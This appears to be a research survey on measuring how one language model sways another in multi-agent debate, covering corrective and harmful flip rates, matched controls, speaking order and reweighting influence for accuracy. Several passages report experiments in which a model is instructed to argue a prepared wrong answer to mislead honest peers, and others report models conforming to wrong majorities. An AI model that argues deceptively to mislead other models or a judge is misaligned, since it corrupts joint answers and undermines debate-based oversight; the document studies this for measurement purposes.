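# Separating persuasiveness from accuracy when measuring influence between language models

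## What it means for one model to sway another

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly work in groups. One model drafts an answer, another replies to it, and the final answer may differ from what either would have given alone. Researchers measure influence between models by how often, and by how much, one model's message changes another's answer. These measurements matter to people who build teams of models and to people who hope to supervise a strong model by having it argue its case to them. They are easy to misread because a model can change its answer for several unrelated reasons, and the transcript may look the same each time.

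Two models may choose different answers to the same multiple-choice question, then agree on one of them after reading each other's reasoning and discussing it for a few rounds. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measure influence in this kind of debate. They put one stronger model in a team with two copies of a weaker one and record what each side answers on its own. After the debate, they keep only the questions on which the two sides began with different answers and the team ended on one of those two. A side's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the team adopted its answer, so the two sides' percentages add up to 100%. The calculation doesn't consider whether the adopted answer was correct.

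A fair record of which model prevailed does not show why it prevailed, so it cannot by itself show that the model was more persuasive. *CRAwDAD* (2025) studies two models that debate questions about cause and effect. One model had higher initial scores, and its opponent gained more from the debate. The paper describes the higher-scoring model as seemingly "better at both reasoning and persuasion". The scores that the models earned alone support the claim about reasoning, but the claim about persuasion does not follow, because a model that is right more often will win more disagreements even if it argues no better than its opponent.

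### The terms

The speaker is the model whose answer or argument another model reads. The listener is the model that reads it and may change its own answer. In an open discussion, every model alternates between the two roles. A judge is a third party, model or human, that reads a debate between others and picks a side. However, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) call the listener a "judge" in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*.

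Ground truth is the answer that the makers of a test have recorded as correct. A model's base accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly alone. A flip is a change of answer after a message. It is corrective if it goes from wrong to right and harmful if it goes from right to wrong. When a question has more than two options, a listener can also move from one wrong answer to another. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) count those flips separately in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*.

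Some questions, such as those about politics or morals, have no ground truth. A flip on such a question is neither corrective nor harmful, but it still shows that something moved the listener. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) built the set of 2,400 questions in *Who Convinced Whom?* with this in mind. On 1,700 of them, they can score each flip against a reference answer, and on the other 700 they can measure a change of stance without treating agreement as correctness.

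Influence is any change in a listener's answer that the speaker's message causes, whether towards the truth or away from it. Persuasiveness, a narrower term, is a speaker's ability to sway listeners or judges compared with speakers whose positions are equally correct. Laustsen and colleagues use the word more broadly to mean a model's average influence across the listeners it meets. Susceptibility is how readily a listener changes its answer, whoever the speaker is.

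Much of the research uses multi-agent debate. Du and colleagues described an early version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In the form that Batra and colleagues use, three copies of a model first answer a question independently. In each later round, every copy receives the question, its own previous response and the other two responses, and answers again without being assigned a side. "Debate" also refers to a different arrangement, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) distinguishes the two by purpose, with the first meant to improve the models' joint output and the second meant to help a judge assess answers that it might be unable to produce or check alone.

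### Four causes of a changed answer

A listener may change its answer simply because the speaker was right. On an algebra problem, a listener that works through the steps can find the error in a wrong solution and confirm a correct one, so it may end on the correct answer even if the speaker explained it badly. In that case, the speaker's contribution was to introduce the correct answer. Qian observes that discussion of checkable questions can quickly converge on the answer of whichever member is right or whichever sounds most confident, and the convergence alone doesn't show which happened. When two models disagree and one is right, it is more often the one with the higher base accuracy, so accuracy alone can raise the number of times a model changes another's answer.

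A model may also change its answer because the speaker argued well. This is what persuasiveness means here, and it works for false answers as well as true ones. A message can be effective for reasons other than its logic. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tests how far length and repetition alone can persuade, for example by padding a message with meaningless text. To separate persuasiveness from accuracy, a researcher has to compare like with like, for example two speakers that both defend the true answer to a question, or two that both defend the same false one.

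A third possibility is that the listener may give way to almost anyone. The definitions in the 2025 study *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* illustrate why this is hard to detect. A speaker tries to convince a listener of a false fact, such as a wrong birthplace for a famous person. The speaker's persuasive power, P, is the share of facts on which the listener ends up giving the false answer, and the listener's resistance, R, is 1 − P. If the listener accepts 70 false claims out of 100, P is 0.7 and R is 0.3, but both numbers come from the same 70 events. A strong speaker facing an average listener would produce them, and so would an average speaker facing a weak listener. The experimenter can distinguish these cases only by changing partners. If five quite different speakers all reach about 0.7 against this listener, the listener is the likelier explanation.

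A listener's answers may vary from run to run, with or without a speaker. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and, under most settings, draws from them at random. If a listener answers C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4, two independent runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If it first answers C and then reads a message from a speaker that favours D, a fresh draw has a 40% chance of giving D even if the message had no effect. For a listener that answers C with probability 0.99, that chance is 1%. Hardware and the number of requests that a server processes together can also shift the probabilities slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures this variation at the level of single tokens, the word fragments that models produce. Base accuracy is a poor guide to how consistent a listener is, because a model can get the same number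 of questions right on every run without getting the same ones right. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) therefore puts the same questions to each model ten times and scores its consistency separately.

Telling a model to reconsider may lead it to drop an answer it would otherwise have repeated. Hao and colleagues call changes that occur without any peer message "reconsideration instability". These changes, like those from random sampling, are not influence in the sense above, because a peer's message did not cause them.

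More than one of these causes can contribute to a single flip. A speaker with the right answer may also have the better argument, and a listener whose probabilities are near one half may be both unsteady and easy to sway. Turn-taking adds another complication, because only the opening message is unaffected by what other models have said. Xu and colleagues therefore take each side's starting position from answers it gave alone. To isolate the effect of speaking order, they also run the same debates twice, once with the stronger model speaking before its weaker teammates and once with it speaking after them.

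### Why the difference matters

Suppose one model in a team answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60 correctly. The team scores 80 if the rest always adopt the first model's answers, but 60 if they always adopt the second model's because its explanations are smoother. In the second case, the team answers 20 fewer questions correctly than the first model would have alone. A measure of influence that ignores correctness could give the dominant model the same score in both cases.

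Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, borrow a standard for team performance from organizational psychology. A team shows "strong synergy" if it matches or beats its best member, while beating the average member is a much weaker achievement. They argue that once expertise can be identified, collaboration helps only if the other members defer to the experts instead of averaging the experts' views with their own. So a team may need its experts to be highly influential.

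Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, put the condition into mathematics. They treat the group's final belief as a weighted average of the beliefs its members held at the start. Each member's weight, written π, is its influence on that question, and each member has an expected error, written r, on the same question. The cost of giving influence to the wrong members is what they call routing regret:

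routing regret = (sum over all members of π × r) − (the smallest r in the group)

If two members have expected errors of 0.1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the weighted error is 0.025 + 0.375 = 0.4. The regret is this minus the better member's error, or 0.3, and it would be zero if the better member had all the weight. The group outperforms its best single member if the average regret is smaller than the combined benefit of having different members who are best at different questions and of averaging diverse beliefs, which lets some errors cancel. Members have no access to each other's expected error, however, so influence has to depend on some visible sign of competence. Bause and colleagues show that following the most confident member helps only when confidence tracks competence closely enough. By the same reasoning, a team can safely follow its most convincing member to the extent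 that this member tends to be right.

Influence between models is more worrying when one of them is hostile. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) includes a test in which a listener hears from four honest peers and one adversary that runs on a more capable model. Influence also makes agreement harder to interpret as evidence. Batra and colleagues point out that when three models agree, they may have reached the answer independently or two may have copied the third, and a user who reads only the final answers cannot tell which.

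### Two aims of measurement

Some researchers want to measure total influence, regardless of whether the influencing model is right. Laustsen and colleagues say they deliberately estimate influence rather than performance against the ground truth. This measure suits an operator who is about to connect models from different developers and wants to predict which models' judgments will prevail, or how much damage one contrarian model could do. A model that prevails because it is right still counts as influential for that purpose, so controlling for correctness would remove part of the effect the operator wants to predict. Chance variation still has to be removed, so Laustsen and colleagues repeat each round ten times and compare the probability of an answer before and after the message.

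Other researchers want to measure persuasiveness with correctness held equal. This interest comes largely from work on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two such systems could debate in front of a weaker judge, and the proposal depends on the true side being easier to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measure persuasiveness by a judge's approval. They assign the debaters opposing answers, then swap the assignments and average the two results, because some answers are easier to argue for than others. This lets researchers compare a model's skill at argument with the truth of what it argues for. A measure of total influence would not, because a very accurate model with plain arguments could score the same as a model with mediocre accuracy and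 manipulative arguments, though only the second is a danger to its listeners.

Assigning sides makes the test less realistic, since outside the laboratory models mostly defend answers they have reached themselves. A persuasiveness score from assigned sides measures a model's skill at arguing, but does not by itself show how much that skill will sway other models in ordinary use. Neither measure is better than the other, but it is an error to report one as the other.

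### How the designs differ

What a score can mean depends mostly on who picks the position the speaker defends and whose decision counts as the outcome.

| Design | Who chooses the speaker's position | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion, with or without a control that removes the message | The speaker, through its own answer | The listener, or a vote of the group |
| Every speaker paired with every listener | The speaker, through its own answer | The listener |
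| Persuasion towards an assigned claim | The experimenter | The listener |
| Debate before a judge | The experimenter | The judge |

When a speaker defends its own answer, how often listeners change their answers depends on both the speaker's accuracy and how well it argues. A matched control, which repeats the procedure with only the speaker's message removed, shows how many answers would have changed anyway, but it doesn't account for the speaker's accuracy. Pairing every speaker with every listener helps separate persuasive speakers from susceptible listeners, but it doesn't show whether the speakers were right either.

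When an experimenter assigns the position to be argued, the speaker's success no longer depends on whether its own answer is right. A false claim may still be harder to defend, so a fair comparison requires speakers to argue for the same claims. If a listener decides the outcome, the score also depends on how easily that listener is swayed. In a debate, both speakers face the same judge, and the usual summary is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's side. Researchers can convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. However, a judge may pick the true side because of what it already knows rather than because of the debate. To detect this, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, have each judge choose between the true and the false statement before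 reading the transcript and again afterwards.

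## Counting changed answers in open discussion

The simplest way to measure influence is to let each model argue for the answer it holds and count the answers that change. The speaker's accuracy affects these counts, so researchers sort the changes by whether they start or end on the correct answer, or record whose original answer the group adopts.

### Raw, corrective and harmful flip rates

The raw flip rate is the number of changed answers divided by the number of answers that could have changed. If a listener answers 200 questions, reads a message about each and ends with a different answer on 50, its raw flip rate is 25%. This figure lumps improvements together with damage, and it includes changes that would have happened without any message. To separate improvements from damage, researchers divide the questions by the listener's first answer and calculate a rate for each part:

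corrective flip rate = (answers that went from wrong to right) ÷ (answers that were wrong at first)

harmful flip rate = (answers that went from right to wrong) ÷ (answers that were right at first)

On questions with two options, the raw flip rate is an average of these two rates, weighted by the listener's base accuracy, a:

raw flip rate = a × harmful flip rate + (1 − a) × corrective flip rate

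Suppose two listeners each correct 60% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones. A listener that starts with 80% accuracy has a raw flip rate of 20% (8% from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right). One that starts with 40% accuracy has a raw flip rate of 40% (4% and 36%). Both listeners respond to messages in the same way, but the second rate is twice as high because the less accurate listener had more errors to correct. With more than two options, the raw rate also includes moves from one wrong answer to another, which neither conditional rate counts.

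Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measure both conditional rates with a procedure they call DuET-PD. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. If it is right, it then receives three misleading appeals for the most plausible wrong option, one per turn. If it is wrong, it receives three appeals for the correct option. The researchers put the question to it again after each appeal, without leaving a record of this check in the conversation. Another model wrote the appeals in advance using six techniques, such as logical argument, expert endorsement and appeals to emotion, and a seventh condition simply repeats the target answer. The results after three turns, averaged over the seven conditions, include the following:

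| Listener | Corrective, knowledge questions | Harmful, knowledge questions | Corrective, safety questions | Harmful, safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Average of nine models | 93.2% | 79.3% | 54.2% | 52.2% |

On knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B corrected nearly all its errors but also gave up nearly all its right answers. The gap between these two rates indicates better than the correction rate alone whether a listener can tell good corrections from bad ones. On the safety questions, five of the seven open-source models gave in to misleading appeals more often than they accepted valid corrections.

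Denominators need care even when the rates are correctly defined. Tan and colleagues write that GPT-4o retained its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases on knowledge questions. That figure is its final accuracy over all the questions, including those it had wrong from the start. GPT-4o began with 55.85% accuracy and lost 51.08% of its right answers, so it kept about 49% of them, or 27.3% of all the questions (0.5585 × 0.4892 = 0.273).

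The appeals in DuET-PD are scripts, not a speaker's own answers, so these numbers describe listeners and are little evidence of who is persuasive. The two formulas also apply to open discussion. Reporting both keeps a listener from looking good just because it is stubborn. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) demonstrated this problem earlier. In half of its test cases, the listener starts out right and a message pushes it towards a wrong answer. In the other half, the listener starts out wrong and a message offers the right answer. Llama-3.1-70B ended on the right answer in 54.5% of the first half and 61.5% of the second. Training it only to resist persuasion cut the rate at which it adopted misinformation on a separate test from 60.8% to 15.1%. But this training also cut its success at accepting corrections to 13.7%. Training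 on both kinds of case raised the scores on the two halves to 80.4% and 68.7%.

### Who else is in the discussion

A listener can't adopt a right answer that nobody in the group has offered. Hao and colleagues examined 1,811 cases in which a model answered wrongly and kept its answer when asked to reconsider alone. In 49.2% of them, none of its peers had the right answer, and in only 11.3% did a majority of peers have it. A corrective flip rate over all 1,811 cases would understate how willing the listeners were to accept a correction, so Hao and colleagues compared harmful changes among listeners that were right with beneficial changes among wrong listeners that had at least one correct peer. By these standardized rates, listeners adopted right answers from peers more readily than wrong ones.

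They also controlled how many of four peers were correct. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A speaker with the right answer would therefore seem ineffective when no other peer was correct and highly influential when others agreed with it, even if it sent the same message each time.

Wrong majorities have the same effect. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), several models judged the same candidate answers and then read each other's verdicts. Excluding six flips made when the listener's peers were tied, 260 of 270 flips (96.3%) went towards the majority of those peers. Models' flip rates also ranged from 0.7% to 26.1% on identical candidates. Counting the flips that follow a speaker's messages would therefore reward a speaker for sharing the majority view and for having listeners that change their answers easily.

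Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied majorities using logic puzzles with a single verifiable solution. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either, and the models must use the characters' statements to work out who is who. Each model, usually in a team of three, first assigned every character a role on its own. The team then discussed one character at a time, and each model could revise its choice after every discussion. Models that began in a correct majority ended with the right role more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, gemini-2.5-flash ended with the right role in 34.4% of cases, gpt-5-mini in 30.0% and gemini-2.5-flash-lite in 3.6%.

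### Sorting revisions four ways

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, follow each answer from one round to the next in a multi-agent debate among three models. At each step, a model does one of four things: it keeps a right answer, keeps a wrong answer, changes to the right answer or changes to a wrong answer. Two rates summarize the changes:

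revision rate = changed answers ÷ all answers

harmful-revision rate = changes that ended on a wrong answer ÷ changed answers

Unlike the harmful flip rate above, the harmful-revision rate is a fraction of all changes rather than of the answers that were right at first, and it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.

In their main experiment, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B worked on hard mathematics problems. The researchers then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b, a different model, in two versions. One version was honest, and the other had instructions to argue for a wrong answer prepared in advance. They measured the honest models' changes at the first revision:

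| Third member of the team | Revision rate | Harmful-revision rate | Changes to a wrong answer, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama-3.1-70B | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8% |
| Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | about 39.8% |

The last column is the product of the other two. With the adversary, the share of all answers that changed to a wrong one rose from 11% to about 40%. The harmful-revision rate was only 0.9 points higher than with three copies of Llama, so the adversary seems to do almost no damage if judged by that rate alone. With the honest peer, changes to wrong answers became slightly more common, but the harmful-revision rate fell sharply because changes to the right answer rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of all answers.

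The harmful-revision rate has little room to rise when nearly every revision is already harmful, so Nilayam and colleagues add a measure they call the flip rate. Among the questions that all the honest models answered correctly at the start, it is the share that at least one of them got wrong at the end. Turning one of the three Llama copies into an adversary raised the flip rate from 13.6% to 30.8%, while the harmful-revision rate fell from 89.1% to 87.2%.

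They also tested whether a different model can protect a team that already contains an adversary. Replacing one of the two remaining honest Llama copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b lowered the flip rate from 30.8% to 6.1%. Some of that improvement may not come from influence, because the flip rate now includes gpt-oss-120b's own answers, and it may be better than Llama at keeping its right answers.

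### Whose answer the group adopts

Xu and colleagues calculate influence share by counting the disagreements won by the strong model and by the two copies of the weak one. They tested ten pairs of strong and weak models on 798 questions from four multiple-choice problem sets. After four rounds of discussion, the majority answer became the team's answer. About 45% of questions qualified for the influence calculation.

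Alone, the strong models averaged 62.3% accuracy and the weak models 41.3%. When the strong side spoke last, it won 58.8% of the disagreements and team accuracy was 66.4%. When it spoke first, it won 79.8% and team accuracy was 68.8%. In both orders, the teams were more accurate than the strong models alone.

Xu and colleagues don't break down the influence share by which side was right, but their averages allow a rough estimate of the share that accuracy alone might produce. The 21-point gap in accuracy comes entirely from questions on which the two sides disagree. If these make up 45% of the questions, the strong side is right about 47 percentage points more often on them than the weak side (21 ÷ 0.45). If a team always chose the right answer when one side had it and picked a side at random when neither did, the strong side's share would be about 73% (50% plus half of 47). The true figure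 may be a little lower, because the 45% leaves out disagreements that ended on a third answer.

The two measured shares fall on either side of this estimate. The models and questions were the same, so the 21-point difference between 58.8% and 79.8% comes from the speaking order. A high share is therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy or skill at arguing. Giving the strong model more influence also didn't always make the team more accurate. When the strong model spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable raised its share to 68.4% and the team's accuracy to 68.1%. Also prompting the weak models to be more agreeable raised the share to 71.4%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%.

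The direction of the order effect depends on the procedure. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 trivia questions and found that the team's accuracy was 8.7 points higher when the stronger model went second. Both models answered independently before the discussion, so the model that opened it was the first to read a competing answer and had the first chance to switch. In Xu and colleagues' debates, only the first speaker answers before reading anything. Debates used to compare two models' influence should therefore be run in both orders.

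### Separating accuracy from the influence share

The effect of accuracy is easiest to calculate on yes/no questions, because exactly one of two disagreeing models must be right. Suppose a strong model and a weak one disagree on 100 such questions, and the strong model is right on 80. Suppose also that the right answer wins 70% of the time, regardless of which model gives it, so neither model has a persuasive edge.

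| | Disagreements | Strong model's answer prevails | Weak model's answer prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model is right | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Weak model is right | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 38 |

The strong model's influence share of 62% makes it look considerably more persuasive than the weak model, but the difference disappears when the disagreements are split by which model is right. Each model prevails in 70% of the cases in which it is right (56 of 80 for the strong model and 14 of 20 for the weak one) and in 30% of the cases in which it is wrong (6 of 20 and 24 of 80).

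To combine the two rates into one score, the researcher can give each equal weight, however many cases lie behind it:

reweighted share = (rate of prevailing when right + rate of prevailing when wrong) ÷ 2

Both models score 50%. The difference between the two rates, here 40 points, estimates how much being right helps.

The correction can also reveal an advantage that the raw share doesn't show. Suppose the strong model wins 60% of the time when it is right but only 20% when it is wrong. On the same 100 disagreements it wins 48 + 4 = 52, which looks like a near tie. After reweighting, its share is 40% and the weak model's is 60%. The weak model argues more effectively, but it is wrong so often that it wins only 48 of the 100 disagreements.

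The same reasoning applies to *CRAwDAD*, in which the more accurate of two models also seemed more persuasive. Working alone, the two models answered 84.16% and 78.03% of 10,112 yes/no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 31% of the questions, and the more accurate model would be right on about 60% of those. If the right answer won 70% of the disagreements whichever model held it, the more accurate model would win 54% of them without arguing any better. *CRAwDAD* sorts debates by whether the first speaker's initial answer and the final answer were right or wrong. These results are enough for the correction if they are kept separate for each model.

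### What reweighting leaves unsolved

The reweighted share compares cases in which a model is right with cases in which it is wrong, but these are different questions and may not be equally hard to argue about. Suppose that, in the 100 disagreements, the 20 questions the strong model gets wrong have an especially tempting wrong answer, which prevails half the time whichever model defends it. The strong model now prevails in 70% of cases when right and 50% when wrong, for a reweighted share of 60%, and the weak model gets 40%. The correction has produced a 20-point difference between two models that argue equally well. Each model defends only its own answer, so the data contain no case of the two models defending the same answer to the same question.

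The questions that models disagree on are also usually harder than the rest. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debate only if their first verdicts differ. On these disputed problems, wrong peers swayed a correct copy in 35–40% of cases. That rate can't be applied to the whole test, most of which may be easy enough for all three copies to get right. The disputed questions also depend on which models are paired, so the same model faces a different set with each new partner.

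The count also depends on when researchers identify disagreements. In *CRAwDAD*, the second model reads the first model's answer and reasoning before giving its own answer. If it agrees, the procedure accepts that answer without a debate. The procedure therefore records no disagreement when the second model would have answered differently alone but finds the first model's explanation convincing straight away. The count could miss the most successful cases of persuasion as a result. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by using standalone answers.

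The reweighted share is imprecise when the speaker is a strong model that is nearly always right, because the few cases in which it is wrong count for as much as all the others. With 80 cases in which the speaker is right and 20 in which it is wrong, and rates of 70% and 30%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points if the cases are independent. With 97 and 3 cases, it is about 13.4 points, so a 95% interval would extend roughly 26 points either way. Adding questions helps mainly by adding cases in which the speaker is wrong.

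The last difficulty is that right answers tend to come with good arguments. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated the soundness of each argument. When models acted on the well-rated arguments, they ended with the right answer more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 55% in most cases when they didn't. A speaker with the right solution can lay out steps that a listener can check, but an argument for a wrong solution must have a gap somewhere. Comparing two speakers only when both are right removes the difference in how often they are right, but one may still explain the solution better because it understands it better. Whether that advantage counts as persuasiveness or competence is partly a matter of definition, and a reweighted share can't separate the two.

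Correct answers may also be more persuasive because the listener already gives them higher probabilities. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a listener to balance resisting and accepting persuasion, then fitted a regression to predict when it would change its answer. The probabilities the listener gave to its own answer and to the rival answer predicted about 96% of the outcomes, and whether the rival answer was correct added no significant predictive power. The listener tended to give correct answers higher probabilities.

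Differences between listeners can also distort a comparison of speakers. On the larger puzzles in Wu and colleagues' study, teammates reached the right answer 80% of the time when gpt-5-mini supplied high-quality reasoning, and 93% of the time when gpt-4.1-mini, a weaker model, did. The two models had different teammates, which could explain what Wu and colleagues call a paradox. The team listed for gpt-4.1-mini included gemini-2.5-flash, while the one listed for gpt-5-mini included gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which had almost never escaped a wrong majority in another team.

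On questions without a right answer, researchers have only the raw flip rate. Qian had committees of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions from international surveys. In the two-member committees, models changed their chosen option in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. Across all the committees, members kept their initial option over a whole debate in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. These low flip rates don't necessarily mean that the models resisted persuasion, because they include many turns in which the two sides already agreed. When the prompt gave no instruction about tone, models reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 64.7–92.4% of replies.

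Flips were much more common when the listener reported strong agreement with a peer's objection. In these cases, the listener changed its option every time in committees of one model or one family of models, and 55% of the time in committees that mixed families. But each figure comes from only 16 to 20 turns, and the listener's reported agreement is itself part of the response the researcher is trying to explain.

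Qian also privately instructed one member of a mixed committee to oppose the other. Reports of mild disagreement rose from 25.7% of the recipients' replies in ordinary debates to 76.0%, but changes of option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. One recipient, Qwen3.8-27B, did soften in a way that a count of changed answers would miss. Asked to rate its own earlier statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), it gave an average of 5.54 after forced opposition and 6.26 after an ordinary reply.

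## Controls that remove the peer's message

Sorting flips into corrective and harmful ones shows where the answers ended up, but not whether the message moved them. Because some answers would have changed anyway, researchers also run a matched control without the message. The question, the listener's first answer, the request for a new answer and the number of rounds all stay the same. The message's effect is the difference between the two runs:

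effect of the message = flip rate with the message − flip rate in the matched control

If listeners change 30% of their answers after reading a peer's message and 22% in a control without the message, the message accounts for 8 percentage points. Without the control, a researcher would attribute all 30 points to the message, nearly four times its actual effect.

The control prompt also has to use the same wording as the prompt that follows the peer's message. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own earlier answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, with no peers involved. It changed 8.8% of them when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. If a researcher used the first wording in the control and the second after the peer's message, a message with no effect would appear to raise the rate of changed answers by about 8 percentage points.

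The same kind of control works for numerical estimates. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a model gives a percentage, then reads one sentence containing another participant's estimate. In the control, it reads only a request to reconsider, so any change in its estimate is the model's own drift.

The difference between the runs with and without the message is a net figure, because a message can also stop a listener from changing its answer. If it makes 15 listeners in 100 change and stops 7 others who would have changed alone, the difference is 8 points. The difference can even be negative. On disputed multiple-choice questions, Hao and colleagues' Qwen3-Plus listeners changed 74.1% of their answers when reconsidering alone and 47.8% after seeing their peers' answers. The difference is −26 points, even though 169 answers that had stayed the same in the control changed to a peer's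 answer.

### Splitting convergence in debate into parts

To see what subtraction hides, Hao and colleagues compared the same listener's responses across conditions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions independently, and the analysis covers 1,040 questions on which they disagreed. That makes 5,200 pairs of copy and question. From the same first answer, each copy answered again in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other four copies' answers, and after seeing their answers with the reasoning. The flip rates were 37.0%, 46.9% and 50.6%. The researchers then sorted the pairs by the pattern of changes:

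| Pattern | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held when alone, adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held in both of those conditions, adopted a peer's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |

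Hao and colleagues call the second pattern strict conformity. It occurred in 960 of the 3,277 pairs that held when alone, or 29.3%. Subtraction suggests a much smaller effect of about 10 points. Of the 2,436 flips that came after the peers' answers, 1,342 were in pairs that also changed when alone and 1,094 were in pairs that did not. Another 581 pairs changed when alone but held after seeing their peers. Subtraction takes these 581 from the 1,094, which leaves 513, or 9.9% of all pairs.

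The sorting relies on a single control run for each pair, so chance can cause misclassification. A listener with unstable answers may keep its answer in the control by luck and change it on the next call. If the new answer matches a peer's, the change counts as conformity. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the 198 science questions three times with no peers and no earlier answer in view, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question differed, so some of the 960 cases are probably due to chance. The definition also misses some conformity, because it excludes any listener that happened to change its answer in the control, even if its peers would have moved it.

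The control also changes the conclusion about whether the debate helped. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 45.9% after the copies read each other's reasoning, but only to 42.2% when they reconsidered alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, although exchanging reasoning used 57% more tokens.

### Reflection over several rounds

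A debate with several rounds gives each model extra turns to think, which could improve its answers without any influence from the other models. Batra and colleagues therefore compare debate with a reflection condition. In both, three copies of a model revise their answers for three rounds, but in reflection each copy sees only the question and its own previous response. The researchers ran all 2,400 questions on three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. These models are small, but access to their weights let the researchers read their internal probabilities and interrupt them mid-answer.

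They used this access to test when a listener settles on its new answer. They took responses that changed the copy's previous answer, excluding questions with numerical answers. They removed all of the copy's reasoning and forced it to answer immediately. If the forced answer matched the one in its full response, they counted the change as already settled.

| Model | Changes already fixed, debate | Changes already fixed, reflection | Average gap on the same questions |
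|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

The last column uses only questions that produced changes in both conditions, so the gap isn't just due to debate and reflection changing answers on different questions. Qwen's overall gap remained when the researchers replaced its reasoning with neutral filler, but shrank from 43.0 to 4.6 points when they inserted reasoning Qwen had written for another question. The extra words alone therefore made no difference, but unrelated reasoning could disturb an otherwise settled answer.

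In many of these cases, the explanation in the transcript comes after the decision it appears to justify, so a researcher can't rely on a listener's written reasons to learn why it changed its answer. The listener may still have used the argument, because it had read its peers' reasoning in full before the forced answer.

The reflection condition also shows how debate affects the group. Compared with a majority vote on the copies' first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points for Llama, where the interval included zero. These figures exclude questions on which some answers were unreadable. Including those questions would raise the apparent gain to about three points, because unreadable first answers count as errors in the majority vote.

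In all three models, the three copies gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. On Qwen, this happened on 9.8% of questions after debate and 6.6% after reflection. On Llama, the rates were 19.2% and 11.8%, and on Gemma, the rate was 3.6 points higher after debate. When the first majority was wrong, all three copies gave that wrong answer after debate 76% of the time on both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% on Qwen and 43% on Llama after reflection.

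Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness on the same question. It is 0 if the copies err independently, so three votes count as three, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together, so three votes count as one. After twelve rounds on questions the copies had initially disagreed on, the debating groups were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and the reflecting groups to 1.70 to 2.10.

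*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, also found that seeing peers' answers increased agreement without improving accuracy more than revising alone did. Disagreement between team members, measured in orders of magnitude, fell from 0.221 to 0.048 when they saw each other's answers and rose to 0.427 when each revised alone. The average error fell slightly in both conditions, by 0.021 with peers and 0.029 without. A parsing fault complicates the comparison, because in 22.5% of the teams built from a single model, a member saw an estimate that differed from the one its peer had written.

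### Answer, reasoning and source

Removing the whole message gives its total effect. Removing only part of it can show what produced the effect. For this, Batra and colleagues measured how far a listener leaned towards a peer's answer, using what they call the adoption margin:

m = log p(peer's answer) − log p(listener's previous answer)

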